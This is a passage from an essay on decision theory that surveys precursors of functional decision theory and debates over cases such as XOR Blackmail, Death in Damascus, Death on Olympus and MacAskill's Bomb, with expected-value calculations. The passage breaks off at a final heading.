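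Gauthier later gave up the original rule. According to Greene, his article "Assure and Threaten" holds that one should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves one better off than never having committed to it. Parfit's hitchhiker passes this test, because paying $1,000 in the city is better than being left in the desert. So does a committed one-boxer who sees a full box, since someone without that commitment would probably have found it empty. A blackmail victim who was committed to refusing but received the letter anyway fails the test, because refusing now costs $1,000,000, whereas a victim with no such commitment would have paid $1,000. Someone whom Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed tails also fails. The revised rule therefore agrees with FDT in the first two cases and disagrees in the last two, where even sympathetic readers find FDT's verdicts hardest to accept.

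### McClennen and Fisher

In Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), a "resolute chooser" works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolve. Greene compares the resolution to dropping an anchor, because the agent keeps judging the act by how good the plan looked when the agent adopted it. McClennen presented his account as "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

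Resolute choosers who learn about the game before the prediction can resolve to leave the $1,000, and will then do so. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the prediction only after the predictor has made it. The agent therefore has no earlier resolution to act on, and McClennen's theory recommends taking both boxes. Any theory that requires an actual commitment has this weakness.

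Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* attempts to repair Gauthier's theory. Fisher evaluates dispositions at a "critical point", the latest time before the choice at which the agent's dispositions could naturally have formed. In Newcomb's problem this comes before the prediction, so the best disposition is to take one box, and the same reasoning applies when the boxes are transparent. The agent need not have made any resolution. In the smoking lesion case, no disposition would prevent the lesion, so the agent may as well smoke. Fisher grants that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer this theory to CDT. He argues that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

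Fisher's approach still depends on when the prediction was made. If the predictor examined the state of the world long before the agent was born, a disposition the agent acquired later could not have influenced the prediction. Judging dispositions by their effects from the critical point onwards therefore favours taking both boxes.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Christopher Meacham's theory came out of a debate about an infinite sequence of choices. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece's utility to her equals its size, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, and expulsion has a utility of −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces,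 she is better off accepting the one in front of her. So she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed Eve's inability to bind herself in advance, not the theory that she followed. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem does not excuse disaster in the original one. The defence would have some force if every theory led to disaster without binding. To show that this is not so, Meacham constructs a rule that tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do:

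CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

CS is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an available act to every decision problem the agent might face. The w's are possible worlds, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The agent finds a strategy with the highest "cohesive expected utility" and performs the act the strategy assigns to the present problem. The colon can be read as conditional probability, which gives an evidential version of the theory, or as causal supposition, which gives a causal one.

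A betting example from Arntzenius shows how cohesive EDT differs from ordinary EDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win it. EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox whichever prediction the bettor hears, because a winning bet on the Red Sox pays more and a losing one costs less. Bettors who follow this advice can expect to lose $7 over the series. If they could bind themselves before hearing any predictions, EDT would have them commit to the Yankees, with an expected gain of $7. Cohesive EDT therefore recommends betting on the Yankees every time.

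Meacham also answers people who ask why it would be reasonable to act on initial credences instead of current ones. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the objection assumes the standard theory. The agent also doesn't ignore what they have learned, because the strategy can assign different acts to different states of knowledge. Demski gave much the same answer to MacAskill's sandwich example nine years later. Meacham prefers to read the initial credences as "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence.

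Meacham acknowledges that the theory has counterintuitive consequences. Under the theory, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar should go there even if she expects to give in and drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. At least in the evidential version, agents should also leave the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, treat this advice about transparent boxes as a reason to prefer FDT.

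### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 but later changed his mind without giving up CDT. He presented a first version of his new argument in 2003 and published it in 2012. His argument is easiest to follow in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of illness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the payment does not depend on whether the person drinks. By noon the person has nothing to gain from drinking, so it seems that someone who foresees this cannot intend to drink it.

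Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, replies that the usual causal graph leaves out the decision itself. If the person decides before midnight, that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Spohn therefore argues that the person should evaluate the decision together with all its effects, and deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few hours' illness. Properly deciding to drink includes refusing to reconsider at noon.

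Spohn applies this to Newcomb's problem by treating the agent's decision as a cause of both the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box then helps bring about the million, so CDT recommends taking one box. Ellery Eells had instead proposed that an unknown factor influences the prediction and, separately, the agent's decision. Agents who know their own beliefs and desires then get no further evidence about the prediction from their act, so they should take both boxes. Spohn would still smoke in the ordinary lesion case. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would avoid the desire and not smoke.

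Spohn's account faces a difficulty because people in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the boxes after the prediction. He suggests that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this when they deliberate, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The need for a commitment before the prediction also limits what his argument can show about transparent boxes, because a person who decides only after seeing the million cannot have caused it by that decision.

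### What functional decision theory adds

The table applies each rule to an agent who sees that both boxes are full. Gauthier and Parfit called people "transparent" when others could predict their choices. They did not use the word for boxes one can see into, so the table's entries for them extend their reasoning to this case.

| Theory | What it evaluates | Rule for choosing | Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full |
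|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier (1986) | Disposition | Act on the disposition that was best to have | Take one, if judged from before the prediction |
| Parfit | Disposition and act, separately | Acquire a useful disposition, but judge the act by its own results | Take both, even if it was rational to become a one-boxer |
| McClennen | Plan | Keep to the plan one resolved to follow | Take one after an early resolution, otherwise both |
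| Fisher | Disposition | Act on the disposition that was best at the critical point | Take one, if that point precedes the prediction |
| Meacham | Strategy for all decision problems | Follow the strategy that is best by initial credences | Take one in the evidential version; the causal version depends on credences about time |
| Spohn | Decision, with all its effects | Maximise expected utility in a causal model that includes the decision | Take one, if the decision precedes the prediction |
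| FDT | Output of the decision function | Choose the output with the best expected outcome | Take one |

Meacham's theory is the closest of these to UDT. Its formula has the same form as the one McAllister gives for Dai's revised UDT, in which the agent ranks whole policies using probabilities that it never updates. Unlike McClennen's theory, it requires no act of commitment. Meacham's agent chooses a complete strategy, so it is closer to the revised UDT than an agent using the 2017 FDT formula, which chooses an output for one observation at a time.

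The dates suggest that Meacham and Dai worked independently. A draft with the same abstract as Meacham's published paper is dated 20 May 2009, twelve weeks before Dai's post, and the published paper cites nothing from LessWrong.

The resemblance to FDT is weaker, because Meacham leaves open how outcomes depend on strategies, while FDT specifies it. Greene shows why this matters by asking whether cohesive decision theory can recommend both smoking in the lesion case and taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The evidential version doesn't recommend smoking, because a strategy of abstaining is still evidence of not having the lesion. The causal version does, but its recommendation about the boxes depends on whether the prediction has already happened, and an agent reasoning from ur-priors has no evidence about the date. If q is their credence that the prediction still lies ahead,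 a one-boxing strategy brings an expected $1,000,000 × q and gives up $1,000, assuming a nearly perfect predictor. The strategy is worth adopting only if q is above 0.001, and Greene doubts that a credence like q can be specified.

According to FDT, the date of the prediction is irrelevant. The prediction depends on the agent's decision if the predictor's model computes the same function as the agent, which the lesion does not. FDT therefore doesn't need the decision to cause the prediction, as Spohn does. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* described Yudkowsky's theory in similar terms, as more or less CDT with a different account of counterfactuals. Greene thinks FDT might solve the problem with cohesive decision theory, but leaves this to further testing.

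In a footnote, Meacham sketches a "global" rule that assigns a strategy to every possible agent, under which each agent should do their part. The rule lacks FDT's link between twins, though it might look like a forerunner of FDT's treatment of them. It ranks assignments by a single utility function, so the best assignment for a selfish prisoner is the one in which that prisoner confesses and the other stays silent. FDT excludes that combination because the twins compute the same function.

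### Which of these works the FDT paper cites

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in their overview that many people had explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT". They name Spohn's 2012 paper, Meacham's 2010 paper and Gauthier's "Assure and Threaten", along with Drescher, Dai and Yudkowsky's own earlier work. Their reference list includes *Reasons and Persons* but not *Morals by Agreement*, so the only work by Gauthier that they cite is the one in which he retreated from the rule most like theirs. McClennen appears only as an editor of the volume that contains Gibbard and Harper's article. They do not cite Fisher, although contributors to LessWrong had compared his theory with TDT. Schwarz recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he complained about the neglect of Fisher and *Morals by Agreement* when he refereed a version of the paper.

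The overview describes the paper's contribution as "a single simple decision rule" that outperforms CDT and EDT without special adjustments for each problem. Meacham had also offered a single rule, and the overview does not explain how the two differ. Greene compared the two rules in 2018, in a Cambridge University Press volume on Newcomb's problem, and thanked Soares for comments and discussion.

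## The argument published in the Journal of Philosophy

In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an argument for FDT by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher. Because intuitions about Newcomb's problem are so divided, they do not rely on them and look instead for cases in which they think one answer is plainly right.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" starts from the premise that a rational agent should consider how the world depends on what she does and ignore mere correlations. It argues that EDT breaks this rule in a case of blackmail, that CDT breaks it when the agent faces an accurate predictor, and that FDT avoids both mistakes. Philosophers who accept FDT on these grounds should also accept one-boxing.

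### XOR Blackmail

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

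If the predictor is never wrong, a homeowner who pays will find that her house is sound and lose only $1,000, while one who refuses will find termites and lose $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. But paying only affects who gets letters, not who has termites. Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, with ten infested houses in each group. The 990 payers with sound houses all get letters and pay $1,000 each. Among the refusers, only the ten with termites get letters, and they pay nothing. Each group loses $10 million to termites, and the payers lose another $990,000 to the blackmailer.

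CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay. On FDT, the homeowner's decision algorithm affects the predictor's forecast, and so whether the letter comes, but not whether there are termites. If t is the probability of termites, *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the value of paying as −1,001,000t − 1,000(1 − t) and that of refusing as −1,000,000t. The first formula slightly overstates the payer's expected loss, because a payer with termites gets no letter and so pays nothing. Correcting this lowers the expected extra cost of being a payer from $1,000 to $1,000(1 − t), but refusing is still better.

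Levinstein and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion partly because they consider it immune to the tickle defence, a claim they make in a footnote without argument. Termites, unlike the smoking gene, don't produce a desire that the homeowner could notice. But as Khan (2023) explains in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Eells's version of the defence requires only that agents know their own beliefs and desires. A homeowner who already knows that she is disposed to refuse can infer from the letter that she has termites. Paying would then no longer be a sign that the house is sound, and EDT would recommend keeping the $1,000.

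This reply has a drawback for one-boxers, because Eells's reasoning also favours taking both boxes. It may also fail if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Huttegger acknowledges this limit for a recent version of the defence.

Evidentialists can also question whether anyone will ever face such a case. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reviewed by Weirich (2015), Arif Ahmed discusses the tickle defence for realistic versions of Newcomb's problem while endorsing one-boxing in the standard version. José Luis Bermúdez goes further, according to Gallow in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, and holds that agents in realistic cases can learn enough about the prediction before choosing that EDT and CDT agree. XOR Blackmail is unrealistic, since its blackmailer is honest and nearly infallible.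 But the paper's main cases against CDT need an equally accurate predictor, so anyone who dismisses XOR Blackmail as unrealistic should dismiss those cases too.

### Death in Damascus

The paper takes its title from a version of a puzzle by Gibbard and Harper. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000 and will die if she and Death are in the same city. Death is a perfect predictor who chose his city yesterday and cannot change it.

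Suppose she is 90% confident that she will stay, and therefore 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. CDT treats Death's location as fixed, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But once she decides to flee, she becomes confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying looks better. Philosophers call this problem decision instability.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) argues that CDT does not tell agents to act on their first calculation. That would be like asking for another card in blackjack without looking at one's face-down card. The traveller can easily notice that fleeing looks better to her, which is evidence about what she will do and so about where Death will be. She should keep revising her beliefs until her evaluations give her no new evidence. With these numbers, she reaches that point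 when she is 50.05% confident of staying and 49.95% confident of fleeing, because both options are then worth $499.50. Joyce holds that either choice is then rational.

Other defenders of CDT differ about how much this balance point matters. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, describes Frank Arntzenius's view that an ideally rational agent is always at the balance point and should perform a mixture of the two acts. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this proposal often depends on miscalculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Armendt thinks CDT needs neither addition. Whenever the agent stops deliberating, CDT endorses whatever looks best by her current beliefs. Since deliberation takes time and would end in a tie anyway, Armendt advises her to "just pick".

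Levinstein and Soares object that the traveller will die whichever city she picks. Death can foresee how she will break the tie, even if she tosses a mental coin, so she actually gets $0 if she stays and −$1 if she flees. Just under half the time, a traveller whose choices match the balance point will pay for a journey she knows is useless.

An FDT agent asks what would happen if her algorithm returned "flee". Death's prediction depends on that algorithm, so he would be in Aleppo and she would die a dollar poorer. She therefore stays. The same reasoning works if Death looks her up in a reliable appointment book instead of simulating her, because FDT treats the book's entry as depending on her algorithm too.

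Ordinary EDT also recommends staying, but an evidentialist who appeals to self-knowledge in XOR Blackmail must consider its effect here too. Khan applies Huttegger's model of deliberation to a similar version of Death in Damascus and finds that the result depends on how self-knowledge weakens the link between act and prediction.

Staying is also the better choice on some theories that use only causal suppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Gallow and David Barnett to compare each act with its alternative on the assumption that the agent performs it. If the traveller stays, staying is worth $999 less than fleeing would have been. If she flees, fleeing is worth $1,001 less than staying would have been. Staying is preferable on this proposal because its shortfall is smaller. Jack Spencer has objected that following the proposal leads to bad choices in some other cases,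 but the proposal shows that one can reject Joyce's verdict about Damascus without accepting FDT.

### Random Coin

Ahmed devised a variant in which going to Aleppo is now free and the traveller can buy a truly random coin for $1 to choose the city for her. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. She is certain to die unless she buys it, which gives her a 50% chance of survival.

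CDT values the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Death is in one city or the other, so the values of staying and fleeing add up to $1,000, and at least one option is worth $500 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the coin, whatever the traveller believes about Death's location. FDT also values the coin at $499, but it values staying and fleeing at $0 each, because Death would have predicted either choice.

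In the blog post *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies that the result depends on what exactly Death can predict. A causal decision theorist who cannot settle on a city will need something to break the tie, and Death may or may not foresee how it breaks. If survival is worth 10 and the coin costs a small fee, the average payoffs are:

| What Death can predict | CDT, if the agent stays undecided | EDT |
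|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does worse in the first two cases, and only the third, Ahmed's, favours it. Schwarz argues that even there CDT does not recommend indecision. Undecided travellers can be certain they will die, so every definite choice looks better than remaining undecided. But no definite choice is stable either. By CDT's standard, travellers who are sure they will buy the coin would do slightly better to go straight to a city and save the fee. Schwarz admits that it is "a little awkward" for CDT to endorse nothing, but suggests that the coin's appeal comes from assuming that some option must be rational. If the fee were the traveller's arms, the coin would look much less attractive, although EDT might still recommend it.

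Joyce has a different reply, which Gallow explains using two vials, one of them poisoned. A predictor who is right 60% of the time poisons the vial she expects the agent to choose, and the agent can pay a small sum to let a coin decide. Joyce says the agent should refuse the coin and pick a vial arbitrarily. But if the agent must first choose between using the coin and picking later, CDT recommends the coin, because a vial picked later has a 60% chance of being poisoned. Joyce suggests that people who want to pay for the coin are confusing the two situations. Gallow sees no good reason to treat them differently, since in both the agent picks arbitrarily after deliberating, and the pick is equally likely to be fatal.

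Another defence is to question the story itself. In the undergraduate dissertation *On Dicing with Death*, Lu argues that the case is incomplete without an explanation of Death's predictive power, and that the intuition in favour of the coin becomes less clear once that explanation is given.

### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares concede that some version of CDT might recommend the coin. Their next case is meant to refute every standard version. The traveller can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death now makes her immortal, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, however, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Her payoffs are:

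| Traveller's choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

The traveller would do better in either city than on the mountain, wherever Death is. Climbing is therefore causally dominated, and any standard version of CDT rules it out, though Levinstein and Soares mention Spohn's theory as a possible exception. But Death will be wherever she goes, so a CDT agent dies in one of the cities and gets $0. An FDT agent compares that with dying on Olympus, which is worth $500, and climbs.

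A committed two-boxer can reply that this case closely resembles Newcomb's problem. The climber receives $500, but given where Death actually was, she would have received $1,000 in either city. A two-boxer who isn't persuaded by the wealth of one-boxers has no obvious reason to be persuaded by the climber's $500. Levinstein and Soares set out to find less divisive cases than Newcomb's problem, but the one that works against every standard version of CDT shares the feature that makes Newcomb's problem divisive.

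Dominance does not settle the matter in favor of CDT, though. According to Weirich, Ahmed holds that the dominance principle applies only when the agent's choice is not evidence about the state of the world, whereas CDT requires only that the choice not cause the state. EDT therefore recommends climbing too. Levinstein and Soares say it does so for the wrong reason, because it treats Death's prediction like any other correlation.

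The climber's higher payoff may be only weak support for FDT by itself. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) argues that for almost any two decision theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other. He also describes a problem with a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. The argument for FDT therefore has to rest on FDT's account of dependence as well as on the $500.

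### Psychopath Button

In 2007 Andy Egan published several alleged counterexamples to CDT, and two of them appear in the paper. In Psychopath Button, the agent can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button. She would like to live in a world without them, but she wants to stay alive much more, and she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

If she starts out confident that she is not a psychopath, CDT initially favours pressing. But as she becomes more inclined to press, she worries more that she is a psychopath. On Joyce's account, she ends up confident that she will not press the button, although there is still a small probability that she will. Levinstein and Soares think this is close to the right answer.

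They think FDT gives a better reason not to press. On their reading, being a psychopath is partly a matter of how one would act in various circumstances, which the agent's decision algorithm determines. If her algorithm returned "press", she would be a psychopath and would die. Whether she was born a psychopath depends subjunctively on her decision, even though her decision doesn't cause it.

They acknowledge other ways to model the case. For example, psychopathy might sometimes bypass the agent's reasoning and control her actions directly, in which case her algorithm's output would not settle whether she is a psychopath. FDT could then recommend pressing if she were sufficiently confident that she was not one. The verdict therefore depends on what psychopathy is, which the story does not specify.

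Ahmed uses a second button to argue that CDT cannot recommend leaving the first unpressed. The second also kills all psychopaths and costs a little to press, but pressing it is no evidence of being a psychopath. As Weirich reports the argument, CDT ranks pressing the second button above doing nothing, and pressing the first above pressing the second because it has the same effects without the cost. If CDT also ranks doing nothing above pressing the first, the three preferences form a cycle. Weirich replies that the reasons for preferring one option to another may change with the options available, so these preferences need not be inconsistent.

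### Murder Lesion

Egan's other case is Murder Lesion, which Levinstein and Soares use in Joyce's version. The agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him has utility 10, shooting and missing has −30 because he will take revenge on the country, and not shooting has 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss. Of those without it, only 10% shoot, and they always hit.

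Given her initial beliefs, CDT values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 and so recommends it. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −16.7 and recommends refraining. Egan thought it obvious that she should refrain.

Joyce replies that deliberation changes the first calculation. As shooting becomes more attractive, the agent becomes more confident that she will shoot and therefore that she has the lesion. Her beliefs settle when she gives the lesion a probability of 25%, because shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as refraining. She will regret whichever act she chooses, but Joyce doesn't think this makes either act irrational. At that point, the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that regret about shooting would be justified and a 75% chance that regret about refraining would be.

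Joyce also distrusts the intuition against shooting, because people tend to be overcautious when one option seems to leave things as they are. Some people are less comfortable with refraining if the despot is on his way to murder ten people and shooting might prevent it. *Intentions and instability* (Bales 2018) also defends CDT, arguing that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. Armendt answers that Egan applies CDT's initial recommendation to an agent whose beliefs have since changed.

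Levinstein and Soares press the objection by imagining a nearly perfect correlation, so that almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost everyone who refrains does not. An agent at Joyce's balance point then shoots about 25% of the time and gets −7.5 on average, whereas someone who never shoots gets 0. Joyce had anticipated this objection and replied that although shooters nearly always miss, people who refrain nearly always pass up an excellent chance to kill the despot, and at the balance point these risks cancel out. If the correlation seems so strong that the lesion determines what the agent does, Joyce doubts that she is making a free choice.

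FDT needs a different graph of the case from CDT's, because the lesion can't change the output of a fixed mathematical function and so must influence the agent in some other way. Levinstein and Soares suppose that it affects which of two algorithms she has. With probability y, the first shoots automatically, and with the same probability, the second refrains automatically. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT recommends. The lesion changes the chance of having each algorithm, but FDT is equally likely to be in control with or without the lesion. The chance of a lesion is therefore still 20% when FDT is in control, so shooting is worth 2. Over all cases, recommending shooting adds (1 − y) × 2 = 2 − 2y, so FDT recommends it.

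Egan blamed CDT for recommending this act. Levinstein and Soares admit that agents who shoot may be worse off on average than agents who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers give much the same explanation for why one-boxers are richer. The comparison with CDT is also uneven. The CDT agent loses 7.5 on average because her shooting is almost certain evidence of the lesion. The FDT agent gains only because shooting is no evidence of the lesion when FDT is in control.

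### What Levinstein and Soares leave for later

Levinstein and Soares present their account as a sketch, to be developed in a series of papers. They postpone a theory of counterpossibles (conditionals that suppose something impossible), which Yudkowsky and Soares had already acknowledged was missing. They also lack an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, which matters whenever a predictor uses an imperfect model of the agent. In a footnote, they say that their preferred version of FDT differs in a few important respects from the one in the paper, but they set these differences aside.

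They also have no general theory of when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that a predictor in Newcomb's problem looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent will take both boxes, because her eyes would be blue whatever her algorithm returned. Death's appointment book, by contrast, is supposed to depend on the traveller's algorithm even if Death knows nothing about how she thinks. *Cheating Death in Damascus* offers a partial test, which uses causal graphs to infer such dependencies from the agent's conditional probabilities.

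Levinstein and Soares say they can postpone these questions because it is clear what depends on what in every case they discuss. That is plausible for Death in Damascus, where they stipulate a perfect predictor. It is less plausible for Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion, because they had to choose among several possible graphs, and FDT's advice depends on their choice.

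## Whether it can be rational to choose a known loss

The travellers and homeowners in Levinstein and Soares's main cases choose without knowing where Death is or whether the house has termites. FDT is harder to defend when the agent can see the outcome of each option before choosing. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, following FDT costs the agent $1,000 out of $1,001,000, which some readers are willing to accept. Schwarz (2018) and MacAskill (2019) described cases with larger losses, in which someone who follows FDT knowingly gives up their reputation, their happiness or their life.

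### Blackmail and Procreation

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone being blackmailed over an indiscretion that would ruin them if it came out. The blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay and rarely threatens anyone who won't. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. CDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because people whose decision procedure returns "refuse" seldom receive a threat. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the threat has already arrived and the victim can no longer avoid it.

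The low price makes refusing look foolish, but it also makes FDT less likely to recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the calculation that Yudkowsky and Soares use for their own blackmail case makes refusing the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. If the blackmailer makes this mistake more often, FDT also recommends handing over the dollar.

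A reader objected that a blackmailer who never made mistakes would never threaten someone who would refuse, so FDT's followers could never suffer this loss. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind, so people who would refuse can still be threatened, though rarely. He also admitted that his verdict was not much of an objection. He thinks it is insane to refuse, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

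His other case, Procreation, concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might well have had none. FDT therefore recommends having them, and its followers in this situation have much worse lives than followers of CDT.

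Blackmail victims who refuse can say that their own character has probably kept other threats away, but the son's character had no influence on his father. His supposed benefit appears only if we imagine FDT giving different advice to everyone who follows it, including his father. Schwarz concludes that defenders of FDT cannot justify its advice just by pointing to the good effects of an agent's own dispositions.

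The same reader argued that the story leads to a regress, because the father must have had the same reason to have children, and so must the grandfather, and so on back to some ancestor who had no such reason. But the father only needs to have believed that his own father followed FDT, and that belief could have been false.

A more serious difficulty is how to count people who never exist. Among the sons who exist, those who follow FDT are more miserable. If not existing counts as a loss, as it does for this son, then a procedure that returns "have children" does better when judged from before the father's choice. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better. To accept FDT's advice, the son must treat his existence as still depending on his decision, even though he already exists.

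### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which agents who are certain about the state of the world and what each option would bring should choose the option with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he offers a case in which FDT violates it.

The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent to see which box they would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing in it if she predicted Left. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person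 in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right. FDT recommends Left. To see why, let ε be the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. Before the prediction, the two policies for responding to a visible bomb have these expected losses:

Policy of taking Left: ε × D

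Policy of taking Right: (1 − ε) × $100, or almost exactly $100

The second formula assumes that an agent who finds Left empty will take it and lose nothing. Left is the better policy unless D exceeds about $10²⁶. For someone who puts D at $10 billion, the expected loss from the Left policy is a hundred-trillionth of a dollar. But once the agent has seen the bomb, Left costs D for certain and Right still costs $100.

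FDT's advice therefore depends on what the agent wants. According to FDT too, someone who would give up more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning to death should take Right. Few people behave as if they had such preferences, since most routinely accept far larger risks of death to save less than $100.

One commenter suspected that the case persuades people because they reason badly about tiny chances of disaster. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. By the same calculation, FDT then recommends Left whenever the predictor's error rate is below about 9%. The advice is much less shocking at these lower stakes, but the dispute about rationality remains, because an agent who sees the fine in Left and takes it anyway, when Right costs only $100, still seems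 to be making a mistake.

Guaranteed Payoffs cannot settle that dispute. Several commenters pointed out that the principle also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the hitchhiker, once in the city, knows exactly what will happen if they pay and if they don't. In another comment, a MIRI staff member describes a good predictor who offers a bet on a fair coin. The agent can win $2 or lose $1, and nobody enforces the bet. The predictor pays a winner only if it predicts that the winner would have paid after losing. An agent who pays their losses gains 50 cents a toss on average, but one who follows Guaranteed Payoffs will keep the dollar after a loss and so never collects a win.

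These examples show that the principle has a drawback, but one can avoid it without accepting FDT. Under Gauthier's later rule, an agent should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves them better off than never having made it. The hitchhiker meets this condition. An agent who was committed to Left and sees the bomb does not, because without the commitment they would have lost only $100. The rule therefore gives a person a principled reason to pay the driver but take Right.

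### Judging a choice by the prior

Demski, the MIRI researcher who answered MacAskill's sandwich example, denies that taking Left is bizarre. On Demski's criterion, the best choice follows the policy with the highest expected utility by the agent's prior, and in Bomb that policy is to take Left. Demski compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who has just lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, since the loss does not show that the bet was bad. The MIRI staff member similarly compares MacAskill to someone who calls airline passengers morons after their plane has crashed.

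Neither comparison quite fits, because the gambler has already placed the bet and the passengers have already boarded, while the agent in Bomb has not yet taken a box and can still pay $100 to avoid the loss. A closer comparison would be a gambler who can withdraw the stake after seeing the dice. FDT recommends leaving it on the table because gamblers who would withdraw it get worse odds. That may be a good reason to want to be a gambler who would leave the stake, but it takes a further argument to show that it is also a reason to leave it after seeing the dice.

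Demski has a precise setting in which the criterion makes sense. Game theorists represent a sequence of decisions and chance events as a tree, and they usually require a plan to be the best available from every point in the tree onwards. In updateless decision theory, the plan only has to be the best from the start. This answers MacAskill's complaint that nobody has said what "getting the most utility" means, at least for problems with a single player, although MacAskill rejects this standard.

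The criterion also needs a starting point. Demski holds that a decision problem should always come with a definite way of putting agents into it, which Demski calls its "construction". The construction supplies the prior. Bomb includes a predictor with a known error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible, and Demski thinks a theory should take them into account. But one could construct a problem by placing an agent in front of a bomb that is already there. FDT would treat that as a different problem and recommend Right, although the agent sees the same boxes and faces the same payoffs. Gauthier's first theory likewise left the starting point open.

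### What the simulated agent sees

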